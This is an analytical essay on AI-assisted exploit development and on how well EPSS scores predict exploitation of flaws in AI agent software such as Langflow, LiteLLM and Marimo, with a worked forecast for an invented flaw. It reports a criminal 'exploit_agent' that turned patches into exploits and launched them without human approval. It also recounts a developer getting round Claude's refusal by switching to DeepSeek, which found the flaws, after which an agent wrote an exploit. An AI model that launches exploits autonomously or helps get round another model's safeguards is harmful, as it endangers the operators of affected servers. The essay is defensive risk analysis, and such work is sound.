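The attackers who reached Marimo within hours had to build almost nothing, so that case can't show whether AI has made exploits quicker to write. A better test is a case where someone had to work out the exploit from the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains software for the programming language OCaml, thinks he saw this happen in August 2026.

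### Ten minutes in a server log

Cohttp is an OCaml library for building web servers. A flaw in it let visitors read files outside the folder a server's owner had chosen to share. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits Sapphire Livingstone with the discovery. Madhavapeddy (2026) adds in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that the discovery came from Claude Fable, an Anthropic model.

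According to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the OCaml security team received the report on 11 August, the proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the fixed version came out on 20 August. Madhavapeddy published the proposed fix early so that other developers could check it, which normally takes a few days. He writes that within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests in the form that the flaw allowed. He concluded that automated watchers follow public code repositories. The CVE entry came 15 days after the fix, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

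The log is weaker evidence than it sounds, because bots constantly try to read private files on any web server they can find. Probes within minutes are not unusual either. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, put up a decoy of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Whether ten minutes is surprising depends on how often Madhavapeddy's site received such requests before 14 August, which he doesn't report. If scans of this kind arrive *k* times a day at random moments, the chance of at least one in a given ten minutes is

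*1 − e^(−k/144)*

because a day has 144 such periods. With one scan a day the chance is 0.7%, with ten it is 7%, and with a hundred it is 50%.

Some details support his reading. The requests matched the flaw's form, which is less common than the plainest version of this attack, and an attacker looking for a cohttp server might well start with the maintainer's own site. But common scanning tools also try disguised versions. Madhavapeddy doesn't say how many requests arrived, from how many addresses, or whether other cohttp sites received them. Checking the previous month's log would do much to settle the question. Even if a watcher did send the requests, the ten minutes measure the time to a probe, and he mentions no stolen files.

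He also tried the attack himself. He asked Claude Fable to look for flaws of this general kind in the affected code, but it refused because he wasn't part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that gives selected companies and developers access to a stronger model for finding and fixing flaws. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then took less than a minute to write an exploit for a server on his own machine.

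This is good evidence that a capable model needs very little help to find a simple flaw in a small library. However, the "rumour" in Madhavapeddy's title was fairly specific, because he gave the model the right library, part of the code and kind of flaw. He also reports no run without the hint, so it isn't clear how much it helped. An agent that searched a hundred libraries for the same kind of mistake might find it in several, and then attackers wouldn't need a rumour. Madhavapeddy presents Langflow and Marimo as further signs of automated exploit writing, but both advisories contained a working demonstration.

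### Tests with and without a description

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws, with and without their CVE descriptions. In the results that Madhavapeddy cites, the agent exploited 13 flaws (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them. With so few flaws, the true rates could be anywhere from about 62% to 96% with the descriptions and 1% to 30% without them, but the gap is much too wide to be chance.

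GPT-4 is several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the design is still useful. Disclosure is more valuable to attackers when a model can exploit every flaw it reads about but finds few by itself. As models become able to find most flaws unaided, the description hardly matters, and keeping a flaw secret protects users less. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that current models are approaching that point for simple flaws.

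Later tests show big differences between models. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Simon Willison (simonw) quotes a benchmark in which agents had to exploit real flaws under controlled conditions. The best agents exploited a substantial share of them. GPT-5.4 was in the middle with 54 tasks solved, and the remaining combinations of model and agent solved fewer than 15 each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than the older 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. Their scores therefore partly measure how soon they give up, and a determined attacker can run them again.

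On 19 August 2026 the security firm Wiz used two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a tool of its own to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). About a day later the team had a working attack that let a stranger run code on Drupal, a web publishing system, and on 21 August it confirmed the same for WordPress. PHP's maintainers received the report on 24 August, acknowledged it four weeks later and released a fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Exploit code from other people was circulating on the day of the release, and a video had helped them write it faster.

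The one-day figure doesn't estimate how long an ordinary attacker would take starting from an advisory. Wiz's researchers are specialists, and they had found the flaw themselves. But their work was arguably harder than an attacker's, since nobody had told them where to look.

There is little evidence on cost. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, estimates that finding the relevant code change takes minutes and getting a model's explanation takes seconds, while the same work used to take an experienced person hours of reading. This is a practitioner's impression, though a believable one. A price per attempt would also be misleading without a success rate, because the cost of a working exploit is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A hypothetical agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time costs $100 per exploit, while one that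 costs $20 and succeeds half the time costs $40. On the benchmark, Opus 4.7 cost substantially less to run than 4.6 but also succeeded less often, so it wasn't necessarily the cheaper way to get an exploit.

### An exploit builder on an attacker's server

Google is the main public source on how criminals use AI models. In May 2026 its analysts described what they considered the first confirmed case of criminals building a zero-day exploit with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably spoiled the attempt. Google warned the vendor, which released a patch. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) nevertheless describes attackers as moving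 towards "industrial-scale" use of AI.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a stronger case. Google found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the program was connected to several language models and continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it without human approval. The server also held data taken from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had reported that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

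This is much better evidence than the cohttp log, because the analysts had the attacker's own tool, but it still doesn't show how well the tool worked. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors, so some of the stolen data may have come from break-ins that didn't use AI-written exploits. Riley doesn't report how many exploits succeeded or how much time passed between a patch and an attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports the case, but it relies on the same Google research, so the two articles count as one observation.

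The November findings also include two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers, which attackers chained together and exploited as zero-days in late August. Within a day of disclosure, researchers, including the security firm Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign, which the monitoring firm GreyNoise tracked, began hitting hundreds of organisations. Analysts believe the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one break-in, the attackers controlled the whole network within minutes.

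A time-to-exploit figure would miss nearly everything AI did here. The first attack came before disclosure, so the figure is negative whether or not anyone used a model afterwards. If the analysts are right, AI gave more attackers a working exploit within days, and the damage spread from a few victims to hundreds of organisations. Measuring that would require counting attackers or victims per flaw over time, which none of the main published series does.

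Google researchers traced this year's growth in exploitation to known flaws. Greig quotes them as saying "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to have models compare versions, patches and published exploit code than to hunt for unknown flaws. This is a guess about motive, but a sensible one, because a patch directs the model to a few changed lines in a program that may have a million. Google's analysts added in November that the material on a patched flaw is finite, so a model has less to search.

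The size of the effect is uncertain, because Google's count of exploited flaws rose sharply this year but VulnCheck's 31-day count hardly moved. AI could have widened attacks on flaws that criminals would have exploited anyway, and that would not change either count.

### Finding, building and attacking

Data from VulnCheck seem to contradict all this. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm's researcher Patrick Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, 14 of which attackers had exploited. That is 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. The list combines Garrity's record of flaws from Project Glasswing with data from a research group at Berkeley.

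The 1.3% figure is compatible with the Google cases because it concerns who found a flaw, while those cases concern who built the exploit. The people who find flaws with AI are mostly researchers who report them to maintainers. An attacker with an exploit-writing model can use it on any published flaw, including one that a person found by reading code. Attackers who have an exploit still may not use it, because they also need exposed servers with something worth taking.

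Suppose attackers would like to use 20 of 1,000 new flaws but can build exploits for only eight, so they exploit 0.8%. AI then lets them build exploits for all 20. It also helps researchers find another 1,000 flaws, mostly in obscure code, and attackers want five of those. Attackers now exploit 25 of 2,000 flaws, or 1.25%. The number of exploited flaws has more than tripled, but the percentage has risen by less than half a point. A stable exploitation rate is therefore compatible with AI having a large effect on attacks, although it doesn't prove one.

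The 1.3% is also imprecise, despite being close to the overall 1.4%. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The two rates aren't directly comparable either, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws from earlier years. AI-assisted discovery has grown quickly, so most of the 1,061 flaws are probably recent, and attackers have had little time to use them. If all of them dated from the first half of 2026, a closer comparison would be the 0.6% of new flaws that reach VulnCheck's list within 31 days. At that rate, about six would have been exploited, or slightly more over a longer window, compared with the 14 Garrity counted.

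So attackers may be exploiting AI-found flaws at a somewhat higher rate than others of the same age. But people look harder at a flaw once it is under attack, and may then be more likely to record that AI found it, which would inflate the rate. A higher rate would still fit Google's findings about the flaws themselves. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study can lead to remote code execution, a higher share than for other flaws according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). If the same holds for VulnCheck's set, an exploitation rate of 1.3% is low for flaws of that type. Many of them may be in libraries that few public servers use in a vulnerable way, or maintainers may have fixed them before anyone else knew.

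Project Glasswing has an even smaller record of exploitation. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs and one was known to be exploited. The findings without published CVEs shouldn't be counted as disclosed flaws that attackers ignored. Some may be duplicates or too minor for a CVE number, and others are presumably waiting for a fix. Somebody with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are fixed, so the one exploited CVE is very weak evidence about the risk from the whole set.

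Garrity concludes that, for now, frontier AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws before the producers do. His data support this conclusion for finding flaws but don't cover writing exploits. Anthropic expects defenders to gain most in the long run but warns that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. Careful release by one company has limited effect, though. When Claude refused to help Madhavapeddy, he was delayed only as long as it took to switch to DeepSeek.

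### What public exploit code is still worth

Prediction models such as EPSS have long treated public exploit code as one of the best signs that attackers will use a flaw. This worked partly because exploits took effort to write, and a person who spent a week on one had usually picked a flaw that seemed to matter. A language model can write plausible exploit code for any disclosed flaw, so public code is now a much weaker sign.

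VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025 for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and reports a 16.5% rise in this coverage. It links much of the rise to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did not work. About 420 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers were on its list of exploited flaws. Even if all of them had public exploit code, attackers had exploited only about 4% of the flaws that did. TrendAI's figures imply about 48,000 CVEs in 2025, so attackers had exploited about 0.9% of all flaws. Flaws with public exploit code were therefore at most 4.6 times as likely to be exploited as flaws overall.

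In the older data from Householder and colleagues, only 4% of flaws had public exploit code, so the same best case would have raised the probability by a factor of 24. Much of that difference arises because VulnCheck gathers code from far more places. AI's part in it is hard to isolate. The number of CVEs grew by roughly 20% in 2025, so if the 16.5% counts flaws, exploit code did not become more common relative to flaws that year. AI probably changed the average quality of the code instead.

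In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new flaws, attackers exploit ten. Public exploit code exists for 200 of the flaws, half of it written by people and half by AI with no regard to whether the flaw matters. Seven of the ten exploited flaws are among the 100 with human-written code, and one is among the 100 with AI-written code. A model that only checks whether code exists gives all 200 flaws a 4% chance of exploitation. A model that can distinguish the two kinds gives 7% to flaws with human-written code and 1% to those with AI-written code, which is the same as the rate across all 1,000 flaws. Version 5 of EPSS is meant to solve this problem, which will get harder as AI-written exploits improve. Checking whether the code works would help only for a while, because even a working exploit is of little use to an attacker if nobody runs the program it targets.

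Flaws without public exploit code have never been fully safe from attack. VulnCheck found that in January 2026, about a third of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware groups still had no public or commercial exploit. More than half of the ransomware flaws were first identified through zero-day attacks, so these groups could clearly get exploits privately before AI could have contributed much. A tool like exploit_agent would extend that ability to less skilled attackers, who used to wait for others to publish exploit code. Forecasters should therefore expect more attacks that start without a public exploit, like those on Langflow's CVE-2026-0768.

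AI also delays the data needed to predict exploitation. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and about three quarters of them contained something that needed attention (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes before they have numbers. The cohttp fix was public for at least 15 days without a CVE number. The vulnerability could not have an EPSS score during that time, but an exploit builder that compares code versions could have started work on the first day.

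## How well exploit prediction carries over to agent software

The cohttp flaw had no EPSS score while it waited for a CVE number. Several flaws in agent software also had no CVE number, and therefore no score, when attackers first used them. Scores for agent software may also be wrong, because EPSS was trained on exploitation of older software. Six flaws in AI products have enough dated scores to check both problems.

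### Six flaws and their scores

An early warning has to come before attacks begin, so the relevant scores for each flaw are those from when its CVE entry was new, from the day somebody first saw an attack, and from some weeks later. FIRST calculates them, but most of the dated scores come from websites that copy FIRST's data, so some dates are approximate.

Two of the six flaws have not yet been described. One, in how the gateway LiteLLM checked API keys, let strangers query its database, which held the model providers' keys. The Dutch government's security centre had a record of the flaw on 28 April (NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-42208*, 2026), but the CVE entry came out only on 8 May, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). CISA listed the flaw as exploited that same day, according to the NVD, so the attacks had almost certainly begun before any score existed. The other flaw is in the workflow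 builder n8n, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's records list it only by its CVE number. It is the one whose score rose from 3.5% to 63.8% in about three weeks.

| Flaw | CVE entry | First observed attack | Score when the entry was new | Score at first attack | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 20 March 2026 | 18 March | 0.5% | None | 27.6% by mid-April |
| Marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | 9 April 2026 | 9 April | — | None | 82.2% on 22 May |
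| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 8 May 2026 | By 8 May | 0.1% | 0.1% at most | 54.3% later in May |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | 8 May 2026 | 11 May (a scan) | 0.06% | 0.06% | 2.1% on 12 June |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | 27 March 2026 | 20 May | — | About 0.03% | 2.3% in June |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | 19 December 2025 | By 11 March 2026 | 3.5% after a week | — | 63.8% after 30 days |

The 0.5% score for the first Langflow flaw comes from the 16 to 23 March report by vuln.today (2026), a site that tracks new vulnerabilities. The report mentions CISA's listing of 25 March, so the score was apparently still that low a week after the first attack. The mid-April figure is from another tracker, stack.watch. LiteLLM's scores come from vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), which gave 0.1% when the flaw was already in CISA's catalogue, and from Secably's *CVE-2026-42208*.

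The second Langflow flaw is the clearest case. On 10 June, cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) still listed a score of 0.03% and the label "Low Risk", three weeks after an intruder had used the flaw to enter a VulnCheck decoy. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) lists 2.3% in an entry from about the same time, though someone may have updated it later. By August the score was 31.4%, according to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines.

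The dated histories for PraisonAI and Marimo also come from cvelogic. PraisonAI's flaw first scored 0.06% on 9 May. The score fell to 0.04% on 22 May, 11 days after the scan that briefly drew wide attention to the flaw, then jumped to 2.14% on 12 June. Marimo's score was still above 80% in early June, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026).

### How many a threshold would have caught

An administrator who urgently fixed every flaw scoring 10% or more, the threshold FIRST used in its October 2023 test, would have acted before the first attack on at most one of the six flaws. None of the five flaws from 2026 had reached 10% when they were first attacked. The n8n flaw reached it between its seventh and thirtieth day, at least seven weeks before CISA listed it, but that would have been too late if attackers were already using the flaw in early January.

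A lower threshold would have helped little. Marimo's flaw and the first Langflow flaw had no score when the attacks began, and LiteLLM's probably had none. Catching the other two would have required a threshold of about 0.03%, which would flag a large share of all published vulnerabilities.

With one success in six, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. The sample is also biased against EPSS. Security firms wrote about most of these flaws because the attacks were fast, and EPSS does better when it has a few weeks to collect evidence.

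The one-in-six result is less damning than it looks, because it is about what EPSS would be expected to achieve on any software. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, fixing the 5% of flaws EPSS ranked highest on day seven would have come before CISA's listing for 23 of the 130 flaws CISA added within about six months, or 18%. For the first quarter of 2026 it was 6 of 43, or 14%. Both shares overstate EPSS's performance, because a top-5% cutoff is easier to meet than a 10% threshold and attacks usually start before CISA lists a flaw.

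None of this shows whether EPSS can distinguish attacked agent flaws from ignored ones, because scores for the ignored ones are scarce. One natural comparison is CVE-2026-7524, a Langflow flaw rated 9.8 that could let an attacker run code. It is not among the 12 exploited Langflow flaws that Reiter and colleagues listed in August, but INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives no EPSS score in its record, *CVE-2026-7524* (2026). PraisonAI's flaw could arguably count as unexploited, since Sysdig recorded only a scan. In that case, its 0.06% score was a good forecast, and EPSS caught one of five exploited flaws.

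A much better test would take little effort. VulnCheck offers its catalogue free to the community and FIRST archives the daily scores, so anyone could look up all 28 AI flaws from the first half of 2026, along with similar flaws that nobody attacked. The sample is small, though. If a threshold caught 5 of the 28 in time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 37%.

### Unfamiliar vendors

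A model can fail on a new class of software because the inputs are very different from its training data, a problem called covariate shift. EPSS is at risk because so many of its variables identify the vendor, and most makers of agent software have little or no record.

Version 4 of EPSS, which went into use in March 2025, gave all six flaws their first scores. The first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have exploited became public that April, so the model that scored the 2026 flaws could not have learned from attacks on Langflow. It stayed in use while Langflow became one of the most attacked AI products.

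The vendor field is also inconsistent for these products. In its record for a Marimo flaw, cvelogic lists the program under CoreWeave, while CISA's entry for the same flaw names Marimo. LiteLLM's vendor is "BerriAI" in CISA's catalogue and "litellm" in cvelogic's record for *CVE-2026-42208*. Langflow appears as "langflow" on cvelogic, as "langflow-ai" in a GCVE entry and as an IBM product in INCIBE's record. If EPSS reads vendor names from records like these, it may split a product's history between several names. It might also score a Langflow flaw partly on IBM's long record, which is of little use for judging an agent builder.

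Retraining should help, and there are signs that it did. The first Langflow flaw scored 24.65% on 5 June, after almost three months of attacks. It scored 98.4% in GCVE's entry of 19 June, four days after the switch to version 5. The LiteLLM flaw scored 93.1% in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), which probably also dates from after the switch.

Part of that rise came from Empirical Security recalibrating all the scores, not from anything specific to agent software. For example, another 2026 flaw went from 0.05% to 0.29% on the day of the switch, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-33913*. Its odds rose roughly sixfold, while the odds for the Langflow flaw rose about 190-fold. The most likely explanation for the larger rise is that version 5's training data included a year of attacks on products like Langflow, though its better analysis of exploit code may have contributed. Because the scores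 changed, a threshold chosen before 15 June means something different after that date.

### A different base rate

Sometimes a model ranks flaws in the right order but gives numbers that are all too low, because attackers exploit a larger share of the new class than of the software in the training data. There is a standard correction for this. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

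*corrected odds = model's odds × [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] ÷ [r₀ / (1 − r₀)]*

Here *r₀* is the base rate in the model's training data and *r₁* is the base rate in the new class. Suppose *r₀* is 1%, *r₁* is 5% and the model gives a flaw a 2% chance of being exploited.

- The odds for the two base rates are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 and 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, and their ratio is 5.21.
- The model's odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, which the correction raises to 0.0204 × 5.21 = 0.106.
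- Converted back to a probability, that is 0.106/1.106, or 9.6%.

Those base rates are assumptions, and the measured ones are much closer together, at 2% for agent software and 1.4% for all software. With the measured rates, the ratio is only 1.44 and a score of 2% becomes 2.9%. Across the plausible range for agent software, 1.5% to 3%, the adjusted score runs from 2.1% to 4.3%.

Correcting the base rate would not have caught any of the missed flaws. Even the assumed fivefold ratio raises the first Langflow flaw's score only from 0.5% to 2.6%, and PraisonAI's from 0.06% to 0.3%. The ratio would have to be about 370 to raise the second Langflow flaw's score from 0.03% to 10%. EPSS scored these flaws low because it had almost no evidence about them yet, and changing the base rate does not add evidence.

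The correction can also make a forecast worse. It assumes that exploited and unexploited flaws in the new class each look like their counterparts elsewhere, and that only the proportions differ. That assumption probably fails for agent software, because so many of its flaws are missing login checks on programs that run code.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of ordinary flaws let a stranger run code, and that attackers exploit 8% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is about 1%. In agent software, 62% of flaws let a stranger run code, so if attackers exploit each type at the same rates, the overall rate is about 5%. A good model already predicts 8% for each code execution flaw, which is correct for both ordinary and agent software. The correction would raise that prediction above 30%, because it counts the same difference twice. The same double counting occurs if the model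 already accounts for attacks on Langflow, as version 5 may.

The two base rates must also measure the same thing. The random-guess score of 0.025 in version 5's test implies that sensors detected attempts on roughly 2.5% of the whole catalogue during the test period, including attempts by bots on very old flaws. VulnCheck's 2% for AI products is a different measure, the number of newly listed exploited flaws divided by the number of newly disclosed ones. Adjusting by the ratio of these rates would make agent software look safer than average and cut a score of 2% to 1.6%. The right comparison would use the share of agent flaws that EPSS's own suppliers saw under attack, but FIRST does not publish their sightings.

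### The same facts, a different motive

The most difficult failure occurs when the inputs look familiar but attackers behave differently. This is usually called concept drift, and in agent software the most likely cause is the value of stolen model credentials.

LiteLLM's flaw lets a stranger query its database, and attackers have exploited flaws of that type in web applications for decades. A small web shop's database may hold a list of orders, while the database of a gateway like LiteLLM holds a company's model keys. Neither the type of flaw nor its severity score reflects that difference.

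VulnCheck's decoys somewhat support this explanation. The first of the two intruders that Reiter and colleagues describe installed a program to collect credentials, and VulnCheck thinks the targets were probably keys for services such as OpenAI and Claude. But the second intruder mined cryptocurrency, which criminals do on any server they can take over. Two intrusions on decoys can't show how many attacks happened only because of the model keys.

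If the motive does matter, the base-rate correction can't account for it. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of database-reading flaws in ordinary software and 6% in gateways, but 0.5% of flaws that crash the program in both. Multiplying all the odds by one number would make the gateway forecasts too low for database-reading flaws, too high for crash flaws, or both. Correcting this requires a new input, such as whether the product stores model credentials, and a set of exploited and unexploited flaws large enough to estimate its effect.

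Attackers' interest can also change while a flaw stays the same. One of the 12 Langflow flaws has a 2024 CVE number, but VulnCheck listed it only on 1 August 2026. Perhaps attackers didn't want Langflow servers in 2024, or nobody was watching those servers.

AI may also be weakening the link between public exploit code and attackers' interest. *FORGE* tested AI agents on 603 known flaws and got at least some sign of successful exploitation on 67.8% of them, for $1.50 each. The rate was about the same whether a flaw's EPSS score was high or low, but the experiment had little chance of finding a difference. The system built its own small application around each vulnerable package, with settings that made attacks easier to see, and 96.5% of the flaws that got as far as a running application were exploited at some level. The study shows that AI agents can build exploits cheaply in a laboratory,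 but not that attackers would want to use them.

### Weighing the two sides

The best argument that EPSS carries over to agent software is that attackers have mostly used familiar types of flaws. Reiter and colleagues classify the 12 exploited Langflow flaws as missing login checks, code injection, path traversal and similar defects, all types that EPSS has scored many times in other products. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) makes the same point about the software around language models generally, whose risks are "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". The n8n flaw shows that this familiarity can be enough, because EPSS scored it high weeks before CISA listed it.

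Scores do rise once attacks are known. Within about six weeks, the first Langflow flaw, Marimo's and LiteLLM's had scores from 27% to 82%. However, CISA had listed all three, and a listing raises a score by itself. PraisonAI's flaw and the second Langflow flaw, which CISA had not listed, were still under 3% a month after the first recorded activity. CISA had also added only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its decoys in the first half of 2026.

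The first argument against transfer is that attacks on Marimo and Langflow began before there was a CVE entry to score. Flaws without a CVE number, such as the hundreds in OpenClaw's advisories, never get a score. This is a serious limit for anyone who runs agent software, although the figures for all software show that it is not unique to agents.

Sensor coverage is probably a worse problem for agent software. The Shadowserver Foundation, one of EPSS's suppliers, does detect attacks on the 2025 Langflow flaw. GCVE shows an average daily count of 10 over the 90 days to 28 October 2026. For the second Langflow flaw, the count on 10 July was one and the averages were zero. By mid-August, however, VulnCheck had recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on three Langflow flaws, including these two. If EPSS's other suppliers detected as little as Shadowserver did, the model's training data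 will show the second flaw as almost never attacked, and retraining on that data will lead the model to predict the same for similar flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), which proposes adding the popularity of exploit repositories to the evidence, argues that EPSS is generally biased towards flaws that sensors commonly detect.

EPSS carries over reasonably well as a way to rank agent flaws that have been public for some weeks, but it gives almost no warning in the first few days. A high score is good evidence that a flaw will be exploited, whatever the flaw's age, though a low score in the first week is only weak evidence that it won't be. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data on 2025 flaws that CISA had not listed by day seven, being in the top 5% of EPSS scores multiplied the odds of a later listing by nearly eight, while being outside it reduced them by only about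 a third. The reduction should probably be smaller for agent software, because a low score may only mean that no sensors were monitoring for exploitation.

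## A worked forecast for a new flaw in an agent framework

This example uses an invented advisory for a popular open-source agent framework. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. The maintainers have released a patch, and nobody has published exploit code or reported an attack. The forecast uses *P(t) = p × F(t)* to give the chance that somebody publicly reports exploitation within one day, one week, 30 days and a year. A scan like the one for PraisonAI doesn't count as exploitation.

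### Choosing p

The value of *p* depends on the comparison group. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, expected GitHub to issue 7,773 CVE numbers from May to December, and only 47 of those flaws (0.6%) to reach CISA's catalogue or an EPSS score above 10%. That group includes flaws in many agent frameworks, but also thousands of minor flaws in small libraries. The rate for AI products as a whole is about 2%. Across all software, attackers exploit 2.7% of Critical flaws within 90 days. By VulnCheck's timing, roughly half the cases have appeared by then, which suggests an eventual rate of about 5%. For Critical flaws in AI products, the counts allow a rate of at most 24%.

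The invented flaw should be much more likely to be exploited than the average Critical flaw, because the program is popular and the attacker gets control of the server at once. But Rapid7 (2026) found that disclosures of missing login checks rose 247% in a year, and attackers may not have kept up. A reasonable guess for *p* is 20%. Values from 5% to 40% are defensible, with the upper end for a product that attackers already know as well as Langflow.

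### Choosing F(t)

One option is to assume that attackers treat this flaw like any other. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's half-year list, 116 were under attack by the day of publication, and the invented flaw isn't one of those. Of the other 379, attackers exploited 75 (20%) within 31 days and 231 (61%) within a year. A Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for waiting times, can be drawn through these two points to fill in the earlier days:

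*F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / 405)^0.59)*

The exponent is below 1, so the daily risk falls as the flaw ages. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, estimated an exponent of 0.605 from 1,362 CISA listing delays and recommend trying values from 0.5 to 0.7. Over that range, *F(7)* in this example falls from 12% to 6%. The close match between their exponent and the one used here is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two catalogues overlap and both contain many late listing dates.

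Shaffer and Voicu apply their curve without a separate *p*, setting its scale from the flaw's EPSS score. This gives a flaw that scores 2% a 9% chance of being exploited within a year and a 19% chance within four, and the chance keeps climbing towards 100%. That is a problem for long forecasts, because attackers never exploit most flaws.

The other option is to compare the flaw only with similar ones in agent software. Five such flaws, one in Marimo and four in Langflow, let a stranger run code and have usable dates. Attackers used three of the five within a week, which gives an *F(7)* of 60%. With five cases, the true value could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the sample favours fast attacks that security firms wrote about. The three flaws attacked within a week all had public exploit code, which the invented flaw lacks.

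A forecaster could therefore give the fast timing one third of the weight and the slow timing two thirds. The fast timing gets as much as a third because an attacker with a language model may work out the exploit from the patch. The fast row's values for one day, 30 days and a year are rough estimates from the same five flaws, and the mixed row is rounded.

| Timing | F(1) | F(7) | F(30) | F(365) |
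|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, like all software | 3% | 9% | 19% | 61% |
| Mixed | 10% | 25% | 35% | 70% |
| Fast, like the reported agent cases | 30% | 60% | 70% | 95% |

### The forecast and its range

Multiplying by *p* gives the forecast.

| p | Timing | 1 day | 1 week | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slow | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | Slow | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 12% |
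| 20% | Mixed | 2% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | Fast | 6% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| 40% | Fast | 12% | 24% | 28% | 38% |

The middle row is the central forecast. For the first day, the timing assumption changes the forecast tenfold and *p* changes it eightfold. For the full year, timing hardly matters and the forecast depends almost entirely on *p*. Better data on how fast attackers move would therefore improve the forecast for this week, but estimating whether the flaw will ever be exploited requires a count of similar flaws that nobody attacked.

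The 30-day figure of 7% is about 12 times the rate for all new flaws. It is also far above what EPSS would probably show in the first days, since Langflow's March flaw started at 0.5%.

### After a quiet week

Suppose a week passes without a report. Of 1,000 flaws like this one, attackers would eventually exploit 200. With the fast timing they would have started on 120 of those by day seven, so 880 flaws are still quiet and 80 of them have an attack to come. The chance has dropped from 20% to 9%. In general it is

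*p × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − p × F(t))*

With the mixed timing, the same quiet week lowers the chance only to 16%, and with the slow timing to a little over 18%. A quiet week is good news if you expect attackers to strike within hours, but it should barely change your forecast if you expect slow exploitation.

The near-term risk depends much less on the choice of timing. The chance that the first report comes between day seven and day 30 is about 2% with all three timings, because each one happens to put ten percentage points of *F* in that period. An administrator who has not patched after a week can use the 2% without deciding which timing is right.

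The base rates behind *p* leave out unreported attacks, so these add to the risk. With the mixed timing, 50 of the 1,000 flaws would have a report of exploitation by day seven and 950 would not. If only half of all exploitation is ever reported, attackers would have exploited another 50 flaws that week, all among the 950. A flaw without a report would then have a 5% chance of having already been exploited. If four in five cases are reported, the chance is 1.3%.

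Reports can also be late. VulnCheck listed one Langflow flaw 19 days after an intruder used it on the firm's own decoy, so some evidence takes more than a week to appear. The LEV metric might help estimate how much the catalogues miss, but testing it would need data from industry, according to NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025).

### If the flaw needs a login, or the service is hosted

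A login requirement should lower *p*, but the published figures don't show by how much. Rapid7 reports that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no stolen password or help from a victim. We can't calculate an exploitation rate from that figure, or from the 32% that Beardsley counted in CISA's catalogue, without the matching share among flaws that nobody attacked. Many of OpenClaw's flaws require some access to the agent first, and at most 1.2% of its flaws were exploited.

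A *p* of 3% with the slow timing seems fair, which gives 0.3% within a week, 0.6% within 30 days and about 2% within a year. The forecaster should first check whether the login actually keeps visitors out. Langflow's default settings logged them in automatically, and if there is a one-in-ten chance of a similar default here, *p* rises to nearly 5%.

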